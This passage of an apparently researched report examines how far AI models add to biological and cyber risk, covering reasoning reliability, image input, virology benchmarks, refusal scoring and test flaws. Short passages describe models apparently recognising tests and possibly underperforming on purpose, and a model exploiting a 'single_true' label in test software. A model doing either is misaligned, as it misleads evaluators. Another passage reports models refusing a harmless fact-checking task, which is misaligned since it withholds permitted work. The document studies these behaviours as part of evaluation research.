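The formula also shows why a sudden collapse isn't proof that a model can't reason. A model that gets 99.73% of Tower of Hanoi moves right, however many disks there are, would solve 71% of seven-disk puzzles, 50% of eight-disk ones, 25% with nine disks and 6% with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the share of puzzles solved can fall sharply even when the error rate per move stays the same.

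A constant error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results, though. A model that made errors often enough to fail around move 40 would also fail about half of the five-disk puzzles, which Claude solved almost every time. Claude's error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a long series of those words. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably chain more than about six steps. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at a success rate of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. Non-reasoning models also made more mistakes when the context included their earlier mistakes, while the reasoning models tested for this did not. Reasoning training therefore seems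 to improve reliability as well as the choice of method.

Newer models still fail on large enough puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, without tools, on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at every level up to the sixth but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. The researchers treat abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching rather than true reasoning, but they also calculate that small errors at a constant rate would produce a sharp drop in performance. The differences between puzzles are better evidence against a single general skill, because you would expect such a skill to make the same model best on most of the puzzles.

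### How much reasoning helps on different tasks

Tests on more ordinary questions also show uneven gains, and the gain from reasoning in one model is a poor guide to the gain in another. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested 13 models on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points, from 61.2% to 73.9%. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by only 2.1 points, from 68.1% to 70.2%, on a somewhat smaller set of questions.

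Increasing the token budget eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192, raised scores by at most 2.1 points on any of four models. The models used only 7–20% of the larger budget, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning is useless. When Iacobacci and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning, scores on competition mathematics rose much further, and the compute-budget study by McFadyen and colleagues found gains at budgets hundreds of times larger. The gains here may be smaller because multiple-choice questions require less reasoning.

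Patel and colleagues measured the gain from each increase in reasoning effort by kind of problem, averaged over models and in the same units of ability as before:

| Kind of problem | Low to medium effort | Medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | +0.42 | +0.12 to +0.13 |
| Quantitative | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Logical | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| Following constraints | +0.17 | +0.21 |

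The gains were smallest on problems that depend mainly on knowledge. The best models also performed more similarly on problems with labels such as biology and chemistry than on other problems. Better reasoning may therefore help less in biology, where a model often needs a particular fact, than in mathematics.

Judgement may not improve. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 short management decisions to test for six human biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Reasoning models were no less biased than ordinary ones, and bias didn't reliably fall as they reasoned for longer. The study is small, and GPT-5.1 never used more than a few hundred tokens on a question. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that gains in mathematics carry over to decisions without a checkable answer.

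### Open problems and unfamiliar games

Results from 2026 make the more sweeping objections hard to maintain. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that its model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. In December, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that computer proof checkers, which verify every logical step, accepted a formal version.

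A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. A long proof also has many steps that must all be right, so these models can sustain a difficult argument well beyond textbook examples. It is less clear whether training merely brought out latent ability, because nobody has reported how often a base model would find the same proofs. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried, and that rate would be much less useful in a field where no checker can pick out the successes.

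ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how models handle unfamiliar situations. An agent has to work out the rules of small game-like environments, which requires no specialised knowledge. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, which seemed to support the brittleness objection. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

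GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around the model accounted for much of the remaining difficulty. Some of the rise since March may come from training on similar games, which would make the test less novel than it was at first. Patel and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that high ARC-AGI scores predict practical usefulness. Even so, a model that had only memorised familiar problems couldn't have made this much progress.

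The first premise therefore looks well supported for problems with checkable answers, including many that are new to the model, but much less so for work that requires judgement or depends on facts the model doesn't know.

### Whether the process matters for danger

On one view, harm depends on a model's outputs, not on whether it "really" reasons. If a model writes a working exploit by stitching together fragments it remembers, the attacker still gets into the server. Apple's researchers excluded tools from their experiments because they wanted to study the reasoning itself. A criminal wouldn't care about that and would let the model write a program, as Lawsen did.

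Whether a model recalls or reasons affects which of its answers are right. A model that mostly recalls will do well on published attacks. It may save a criminal time, but it adds less to the risk because the information was already available. Severe attacks often involve something unfamiliar, such as an oddly configured network or a lab culture that won't grow. If the model is unreliable on such problems, a user who can't judge its answers may not be able to use them.

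How reliable a model needs to be depends on how soon its mistakes show up. Suppose a hacking task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If it couldn't correct its mistakes, it would complete the task only 12% of the time. But a wrong line of code usually fails at once, and the model can read the error and try again. With three independent tries at each step, it would get past each step 99.9% of the time and complete the task 98% of the time. Retrying is riskier on a monitored network, but an attacker can often practice on a private copy of the software first.

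Now suppose a laboratory procedure also has 20 steps, with the same 90% accuracy, but a mistake becomes apparent only six weeks later, when nothing has grown. Each full run still has a 12% chance of success. A beginner would need about eight runs on average, or nearly a year, and might not learn from a failed run which step went wrong. Without any checks along the way, the model would need 99.9% accuracy on each step to raise the chance of success to 98%.

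Models' unreliability is therefore more reassuring about beginners in biology than about hackers. It protects less against experienced biologists, who would notice many mistakes earlier. A model that could recognise a failing culture from a photograph might help beginners notice some mistakes earlier too.

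## What image and screen input adds

Image input could make models more dangerous in biology even if their knowledge and reasoning stayed the same, because beginners can photograph problems they can't describe. Any added risk depends on how well models interpret images and how much information an image adds to the user's description.

### How a model reads an image

Inside a model, every text token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers of a fixed length, often several thousand. To handle an image, a multimodal model has to turn it into vectors of the same kind. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

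1. Software resizes the image and cuts it into square patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into squares 32 pixels wide, gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.
2. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so each patch becomes a list *x* of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.
3. The model multiplies this list by a grid of weights *W* that it learned in training, and adds a vector *p* that marks where in the image the patch came from. The patch's vector is therefore *v* = *Wx* + *p*.
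4. A part of the model called the image encoder compares the patches with each other and adjusts their vectors. A patch that shows only a curved edge can then carry the information that the edge belongs to a cell.
5. The model converts the results to the length it uses for text, puts them in the same series as the vectors for the user's words, and processes them all together.

In training, the model meets vast numbers of images alongside text about them, so it learns which visual patterns go with which words.

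Resizing can destroy detail. If software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, only a sixteenth of the pixels remain, and a cell that was 12 pixels across shrinks to 3. A user can crop the photograph first, but only if they know which part matters. Images can also use many tokens. If a screenshot takes about 1,000 tokens, an agent that looks at the screen after each of 200 actions will process about 200,000 tokens of screenshots.

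### Screens, figures and faces

Image input could contribute to harm in at least four ways. A model could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, operate software by viewing the screen, read scientific figures and diagrams, or identify or locate a person from a picture. The evidence is strongest for diagnosing experiments, because researchers have compared models with experts on that task.

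An agent that operates a screen receives a screenshot and writes out an action, such as a click at a certain point. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes how, in July 2025, OpenAI combined an agent of this kind, which used a remote web browser, with a research tool and a command line. Agents that operate a screen, such as GPT-6 Astra, are now ordinary products.

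It is less clear how much screen input adds to the danger, because an agent can often reach the same goal through text. Most hacking tools run from a command line. In the hacking tests in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models worked on machines with no graphical display. Even laboratory equipment may not require a screen. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model did well on a task that involved writing a program to make a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA. Screen input should matter most for software that an agent can't operate through text, like an old control program or a website that blocks automated access.

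OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which brought stronger safeguards. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision was about biological help in general, so it isn't evidence that operating a screen is dangerous in itself.

Reading figures matters because biologists often publish their key results as images. FigQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, tests this skill. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the collection FigQA belongs to less informative about biological weapons than tests of practical virology, because the collection covers published information about biology in general.

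SecureBio's testers showed an early version of GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, which would be harder for the model to have memorised. It interpreted both correctly and identified why they mattered, but this was a single example and an expert chose the figures. The testers also found that the model sometimes misread published papers, and its answers kept supporting the false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. A beginner might never spot such an error.

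Models still struggle with messier material. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) tested five models on 750 research tasks written by working scientists. About half the tasks came with attachments, including microscope images, photographs of gels, documents and data files. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5. On 171 tasks, every model failed. Many of the attachments weren't images, so these results don't show how much poor image reading contributed to the failures.

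A model might use a shop sign or the style of the buildings in a photograph to work out where it was taken, which could help a stalker or someone planning to attack a particular person. The harm to the victim would be serious, but this ability adds little to the case that models are making epidemics or major cyberattacks more likely.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether models can help with practical laboratory work on viruses. It largely tests tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down and mostly learned by practice. Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

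According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, along with material it considered too hazardous. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. They cover methods that could be misused but are also standard in researchers' everyday, legitimate work.

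To get a human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists questions in the areas they said they knew best. The virologists could use the internet, as Ho and Berg point out, but averaged 22.1%.

| Model | Score | Share of virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Early GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

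Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model that had outscored every virologist by then. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the test, and GPT-5.5 didn't refuse any of the questions.

The scores look low partly because a typical question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74^5). A model would need to judge each statement correctly about 88% of the time to score 52%, as GPT-5.5 did. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 is still clearly ahead of the average virologist, but by about 14 percentage points on individual statements rather than 30 on whole questions.

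The answer key also reflects only what a few virologists agreed on, so a model that outscores virologists is better at giving the consensus answer, but not necessarily better at virology overall. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned the views of many specialists, while any one virologist has seen only part of the field. Consensus answers are still useful to someone with a failing experiment, who would otherwise have to ask several colleagues. But SecureBio has found questions on which models consistently disagree with the key, and it isn't always obvious that the key is right.

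Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, so broad knowledge and image input were enough to pass that mark without extended reasoning. Later reasoning models scored much higher, but they also had more and better training of other kinds, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. More recent results on SecureBio's public dashboard show capabilities in biology still rising.

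### Scores with and without images

Because 221 of the 322 questions include an image, it is tempting to read a high score as proof that a model can see what is wrong with an experiment. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the two kinds of question:

overall score = (221 × image score + 101 × text-only score) / 322.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% overall, or about 167 questions. Even if it had answered all 101 text-only questions correctly, it would still have needed to get about 66 of the image questions right, or 30%. It must therefore have done reasonably well on the image questions.

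However, a model can sometimes answer an image question without using the image. If the text says that a virologist infected some cells three days ago, used a certain stain and saw no signal, a knowledgeable reader may guess the fault without looking at the photograph. SecureBio also reports scores on the text-only questions, but comparing those with scores on the full set can't show whether models use the images either, because the two sets contain different questions and one may be harder than the other.

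SecureBio's two text-only tests, modelled on its virology test, show that models can outscore experts without image input. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the first, which covers basic techniques in molecular biology, and 64.7% on the second, which covers especially worrying human pathogens. It again outscored every expert who took part in either test.

An older result from OpenAI points the same way. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which accept only text. It tested the larger one, along with several other models, on 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI called the set multimodal, yet every model beat the human average of 40%, including the one that couldn't see. Perhaps OpenAI left out the questions with images for that model, or perhaps it could answer many of them from the text. The highest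 score went to o3, which does accept images, but o3 was also the stronger model on most of OpenAI's other biology tests. (The human average is higher here than on the Virology Capabilities Test, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.)

OpenAI wrote that being text-only "inherently limits" the model's use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. That seems likely, but the test results don't show how large the limitation is.

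Whether a model has to write its own answer or can choose from a list may matter more than whether the question includes images. In the same set of evaluations, OpenAI asked models to explain in their own words what had gone wrong in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had written down from experience. This test used no images, and every model, including o3, scored below 36.4%, the level that marked the top fifth of the experts. Models were better at picking the right diagnosis from a list than at producing one, and a beginner in a laboratory has no such list.

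### What beginners did with a camera

The best evidence about how people use image input comes from the mid-2025 laboratory trial of 153 beginners reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of these beginners, 77 had access to leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. All the participants had a phone from the researchers and four hours of training in using models, including image tools. Over the next eight weeks, only 60% of the group with models uploaded an image.

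The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude and counted only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. Claude produced about a quarter of the model text participants received, so some participants counted as non-users may have sent it photographs.

The researchers then checked whether people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in a dish. They chose this task because too few people completed the harder ones. It also suits the question because judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. People whose number of uploads was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much people differ) had 0.95 times the odds of success, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.52, so the data are compatible with either lower or higher odds.

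That range is wide. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at cell culture, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. From that baseline, one standard deviation more uploads would be associated with a 68% chance of success, with an interval from 57% to 77%. The trial therefore found no sign that images helped, but it can't exclude a gain of eight percentage points or a loss of twelve.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose when to upload images. Someone whose cells are thriving has little reason to photograph them, while someone whose attempts keep failing may upload many pictures. Uploads would then correlate with failure even if every answer helped. They could instead correlate with success if the most diligent participants both uploaded more and worked harder at everything else.

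As with image use, heavier use of the models overall wasn't reliably associated with success (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). If the lack of association meant that images were useless, it would also mean that text was useless, which the trial was too small to show.

Participants did value visual information. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to recognise healthy cells, better than an exchange of text. Most discussion of multimodal risk has been about showing a model photographs of a beginner's work, but a video of how the work should look may matter more to someone with no laboratory experience.

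### Underused help or a small addition

These findings fit two different views. On one view, image input could help beginners, but they haven't yet learned to use it. About 40% of the group with models apparently never tried it, even though AISI found that year that models could already outdo experts at troubleshooting from photographs. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that these features may be useful for troubleshooting but suspects that more data is needed to know. If this view is right, danger could grow without any improvement in the models, because people get used to sending them photographs.

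On the other view, images add little to what a model can already do with text. Models have the same lead over experts on text-only tests, a text-only model beat the human average on a supposedly multimodal test, and people who uploaded more images were no more successful. If this view is right, the models' advantage comes mostly from knowledge and reasoning.

Both views could be right about different people. A trained virologist can describe the relevant features of a dish, so a model loses little by not seeing it. A beginner can't do this reliably and may leave out the detail needed to find the answer. Virologists wrote the test questions, including the descriptions that accompany the images, so these tests probably understate how much an image helps a beginner. But a beginner also has to realise that something is wrong, photograph the right part of it in focus, and then carry out the advice.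 In the tests, experts have already done the first two steps, and the third isn't tested.

To tell which view is right, researchers would need to give the same model the same task with and without the image. None of the results above comes from such a test. The trial let participants choose whether to upload images, SecureBio's text-only questions differ from its image questions, and gpt-oss differs from o3 in much more than its lack of image input.

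One version of the experiment would be cheap, because the 221 image questions already exist. A tester could run each question through one model in four forms:

- with the image
- with the image removed
- with an expert's description in place of the image
- with a beginner's description in place of the image

Researchers often rerun image tests without the picture to see how often a model can guess the answer from the wording alone. For misuse, the most informative comparison would be between the model's scores with the image and its scores with a beginner's description of it. If the model scored 20 percentage points higher with the image, photographs would be giving it information that beginners can't put into words. If the scores were about the same, blocking image uploads would do little to keep dangerous help from beginners. A fair test would also have to remove any part of the written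 question that interprets the image.

A trial with people would be more convincing but much harder. Researchers would give everyone the same model and randomly choose who could upload images. Suppose image input raised success at cell culture from 69% to 79%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 300 people in each group, for a total nearly four times that of the 2025 trial. According to METR, that trial cost $1.9 million, although most of the cost was fixed and wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of participants. A smaller trial could detect only a very large effect. Researchers would also need to teach participants when a photograph would be useful, or the trial would again measure participants' habits as much as the model's ability to interpret images.

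## How dangerous capabilities are measured

Researchers cannot safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so they test parts of the task. The easiest tests to run are biology quizzes, but answering questions is very different from causing harm. The most realistic tests are trials in which people do laboratory work with a model's help, and these take months.

Most assessments combine several kinds of test. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI gave SecureBio about a week with two early versions of GPT-5.5. SecureBio used four sets of questions, two sets of tasks for agents and 542 prompts to test whether a model refuses the right requests. Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours talking to the models.

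### Knowledge questions

A knowledge test measures how many facts a model gets right. WMDP-Biology, for example, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons, but leaves out the most sensitive details. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models, and all of them beat the human experts' score of 60.5%. One was a small open-weight version of Llama that found the mistake in only 2.3% of faulty laboratory procedures. The human score came from just two experts, who had up to a week but couldn't look anything up.

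A high score on such a test shows that a model has learned published facts, which an attacker might also find in a textbook. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the harder work unless it can look things up.

SecureBio's hardest knowledge test has 96 questions on topics that only a handful of specialists know. The model writes its own answer, and a grader checks it against a list of points the answer must or must not contain. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, higher than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Someone with this kind of knowledge could contribute to advanced research, but a beginner might not know what to ask the model.

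### Troubleshooting questions

Troubleshooting questions, such as those in SecureBio's virology test, come closer to testing the help a person in a laboratory needs. Testers mark the answers against an expert-written key and compare the model's results with those of scientists who do similar work.

The form of the answer makes a big difference. In ProtocolQA, a model chooses a remedy from a list. In BioLP-Bench, it reads a procedure and has to find a planted error, with no list to choose from. Shanghai AI Lab ran three models on both tests with their reasoning switched off and then on:

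| | ProtocolQA: off | ProtocolQA: on | BioLP-Bench: off | BioLP-Bench: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 73.2% | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 63.0% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 52.8% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Human experts | 79.0% | | 38.4% | |

Reasoning raised scores by 10 to 23 percentage points on ProtocolQA, where the models could choose from a list, but by only 2 to 4 on BioLP-Bench, where they had to find the error themselves. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that better reasoning translates directly into solving biological problems, but its ProtocolQA results support that much better than its BioLP-Bench results do. The ProtocolQA figures are rough because the test has only 108 questions, and the small gains on BioLP-Bench's 800 cases could partly be chance.

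Newer models still do worse on open questions, which require them to write their own answers. OpenAI rewrote the ProtocolQA questions in this form. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 41% on them, while a scientist at the 80th percentile (better than 80% of the experts) scored 54%. However, Astra did pass the experts' 80th percentile on open questions about 52 unpublished procedures, which no model OpenAI tested in August 2025 had done.

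A model that scores high on troubleshooting can diagnose a fault once someone has noticed it and described it well. If a model scores low, its advice would probably often mislead a beginner, though an experienced biologist might still get useful ideas from it.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model has to do the work, not just describe it. SecureBio's first set has three tasks that combine biology with programming. The second has nine tasks in which the model uses specialised biology software for stages of a protein-design project, from planning to choosing among finished designs. The testers score the result, for instance by comparing the model's file with one prepared by a person. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on the first set. On the second, SecureBio has expert scores for only three of the nine tasks, and the model refused so often that its results provide little information.

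A high score shows that a model can do computer work that a user would otherwise need training to do, but not that the resulting design would work in a laboratory, because nobody makes it. A low score can result from a trivial error. SecureBio's reviewers thought GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology, but it sometimes submitted a program with faulty indentation, which a user with a little programming experience could correct in a minute.

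Test materials are also tidier than real laboratory data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks using raw data from routine experiments, because the images scientists select for papers may hide how ambiguous everyday results are.

### Conversations with experts

Experts can follow up on a model's answers, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. SecureBio's three biologists, who had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but gave no score. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments similar to those in an unpublished study.

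The biologists found that the model usually gave general direction but left out practical details. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the model helps beginners, but that someone with experience might benefit from learning which parts of a project are hard. It would be hard to tell from a test score how the model's help differs between these two groups.

When experts get a dangerous answer from a model, we learn that it can produce one, at least when a knowledgeable person asks, but not how often this happens or whether a beginner could get the same answer. A reassuring finding depends heavily on who asked the questions and for how long. In this case, the model refused so many questions in two of the biologists' own specialities that they couldn't find the limits of its knowledge.

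### Trials with people

In a trial, researchers randomly give some beginners a model and the rest only the internet, then compare how far each group gets. If the group with the model does much better, that is direct evidence of uplift, at least for the task tested.

If the groups do equally well, the model may have given bad advice, the participants may not have understood good advice, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Researchers can sometimes tell which happened by reading the conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

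SecureBio's week-long assessment of GPT-5.5 was too short to include a laboratory trial. These trials take so long that developers have usually released newer models by the time the results appear.

### How to count refusals

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 7%. If testers leave refusals out, it scores 70%, which SecureBio calls a "refusal-corrected" score. OpenAI counts refusals as right to get an upper limit, which would give the model 97%. The model's ability is what it would score if it tried to answer every question, and none of these methods measures that.

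The 70% is unreliable partly because it is based on only ten questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. The model's refusals are a bigger problem because they determined which ten questions counted. Models tend to refuse questions that look dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. If the model would have got 40% of the refused questions right, its accuracy across all the questions would be 43%. If the refused questions were about well-known diseases covered in textbooks, it might have got 80% of them right, which would make its overall accuracy 79%.

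Models may also refuse harmless questions because of their subject. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research using papers he already had. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he ended up checking the facts himself.

Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially worrying pathogens but scored higher on the rest than GPT-5.5, which refused almost none. These results don't show which model knows more.

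OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's scores both ways on the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help beginners make known biological weapons:

| Test | Expert mark | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA with open answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
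| 52 unpublished procedures, open answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The choice between the two scores changes the conclusion only on the tacit knowledge test, where they correspond to 38 and 54 right answers out of 60. The model must have refused, or only partly answered, the 16 questions that make up the difference. It would have needed to get 10 of them right to reach the experts' 80%, and nobody knows whether it could have. Astra also refused more than earlier models did on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to those refusals, not to greater ability.

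A model can refuse a task and still help with it. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a harmless alternative and then gave an answer that also solved the original problem. On one planning task, every attempt contained a refusal, yet the model still earned marks. If testers discard all such attempts, they miss help that a user would have received.

The best way to keep refusals from hiding a model's capabilities is to test a version that wasn't trained to refuse, which only the developer can provide. The two versions' scores may still differ for reasons other than refusals. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, the version without refusals scored slightly lower than the ordinary one.

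Refusal rates can change quickly while ability stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that refused 2% of requests on a sensitive design task when OpenAI's external filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If refusals counted as wrong answers, the score would have fallen to zero within weeks, although the underlying model was the same.

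### Errors that make the danger look larger

A model can score higher on a test without being more capable if its training data included the questions. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on a test of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript code, even at its lowest reasoning setting. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Memory probably inflated the first score, but Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the second version, where it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

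A clue in the test software can have the same effect. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model was given five candidate proteins and had to find those that would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. A label in the software contained the words "single_true", and some intermediate versions of Astra inferred from it that only one protein was correct. With that information, a model could score 20% by picking at random. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 30%, so the label could have given a model with no knowledge of proteins a score two-thirds as high as the threshold. OpenAI is retiring the test.

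Multiple-choice questions may also contain accidental clues, for instance if the true statements tend to be longer. SecureBio has written a second version of its virology test that makes such clues harder to exploit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each scored about the same on both versions, so the clues probably weren't raising their scores much.

Weak human comparisons make models look more impressive. An expert who spends ten minutes per question on a paid questionnaire will do worse than the same expert at work, who can read for an afternoon, ask a colleague or run a small experiment. A model that scores better than the experts may therefore be better only than experts working quickly and alone. SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test, which makes individual scores less certain.

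### Errors that make the danger look smaller

Tests can underestimate a model's abilities when elicitation is weak, for example because of the token limits described earlier, poor instructions or missing tools. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because further training or better supporting software might draw out more ability. SecureBio didn't systematically try to get around GPT-5.5's refusals, so its biologists probably saw less of the model's ability than a determined user could draw out.

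A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by deliberately doing worse. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A saturated test can overstate or understate a model's danger. When every model beats the experts, as on WMDP-Biology, even weak models look alarming. Once scores reach their ceiling, a more dangerous model scores about the same as the last one. That ceiling can be well below 100% if some questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. OpenAI thinks two of its four tests of help for beginners may be saturated and is considering retiring both. On one of them, Astra scored only 48% before the adjustment for refusals.

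These errors don't necessarily cancel out. A knowledge test with leaked questions and a hurried group of experts will exaggerate the danger, while a long agent task with a small token budget will understate it.

### Predicting unpublished experiments

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI began to rely more on data that models can't have seen. It did this mainly to test for a higher level of danger, where a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat. An older test had used a prediction program to judge the models' DNA designs, and OpenAI worried that it would become hard to tell whether a model understood the biology or had only learned to reproduce the program's mistakes.

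One replacement uses measurements of 411 small changes to SHP2, a human protein that is not itself a threat. The model is given the results for about half the changes and predicts the rest. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average every time. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and its predecessor 0.30, against a threshold for concern of 0.60. In two other new tests, models predict how viruses interact with their hosts and how viruses evolve. Astra stayed below the threshold on all three new tests and on an older one involving a virus used in gene therapy. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports that the company used the same four tests on its specialised biology model in October.

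The thresholds have much weaker support than the data. OpenAI set those for the three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.60 or is safe at 0.40.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) adds several exploratory tests, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes:

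- **Bio-Probe** asks a model how likely it is that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics had obtained but not published.
- **EUREKA-Bench** asks a model to invent a new method for a prediction problem in biology. Testers score the method's accuracy and its novelty separately.
- **A simulated laboratory** from Sequitur Research tests whether a model can carry out several weeks of work by itself. It has to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data.

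Bio-Probe avoids leaked answers, but it has only 21 results. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 15 right about 4% of the time, so a model would need to do very well before testers could be confident that it wasn't lucky. The laboratory test is closer to real work than a quiz, but a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of. The test also assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is more relevant to a large organisation than to a beginner. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying.

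OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to prompt a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards for ideas for new threats, using short, open-ended prompts as a beginner might. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is somewhat reassuring, because refusals can't explain the result. But the conclusion rests on the judgement of two people, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI is keeping the details secret for safety reasons.

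### Reporting standards and the distance to risk

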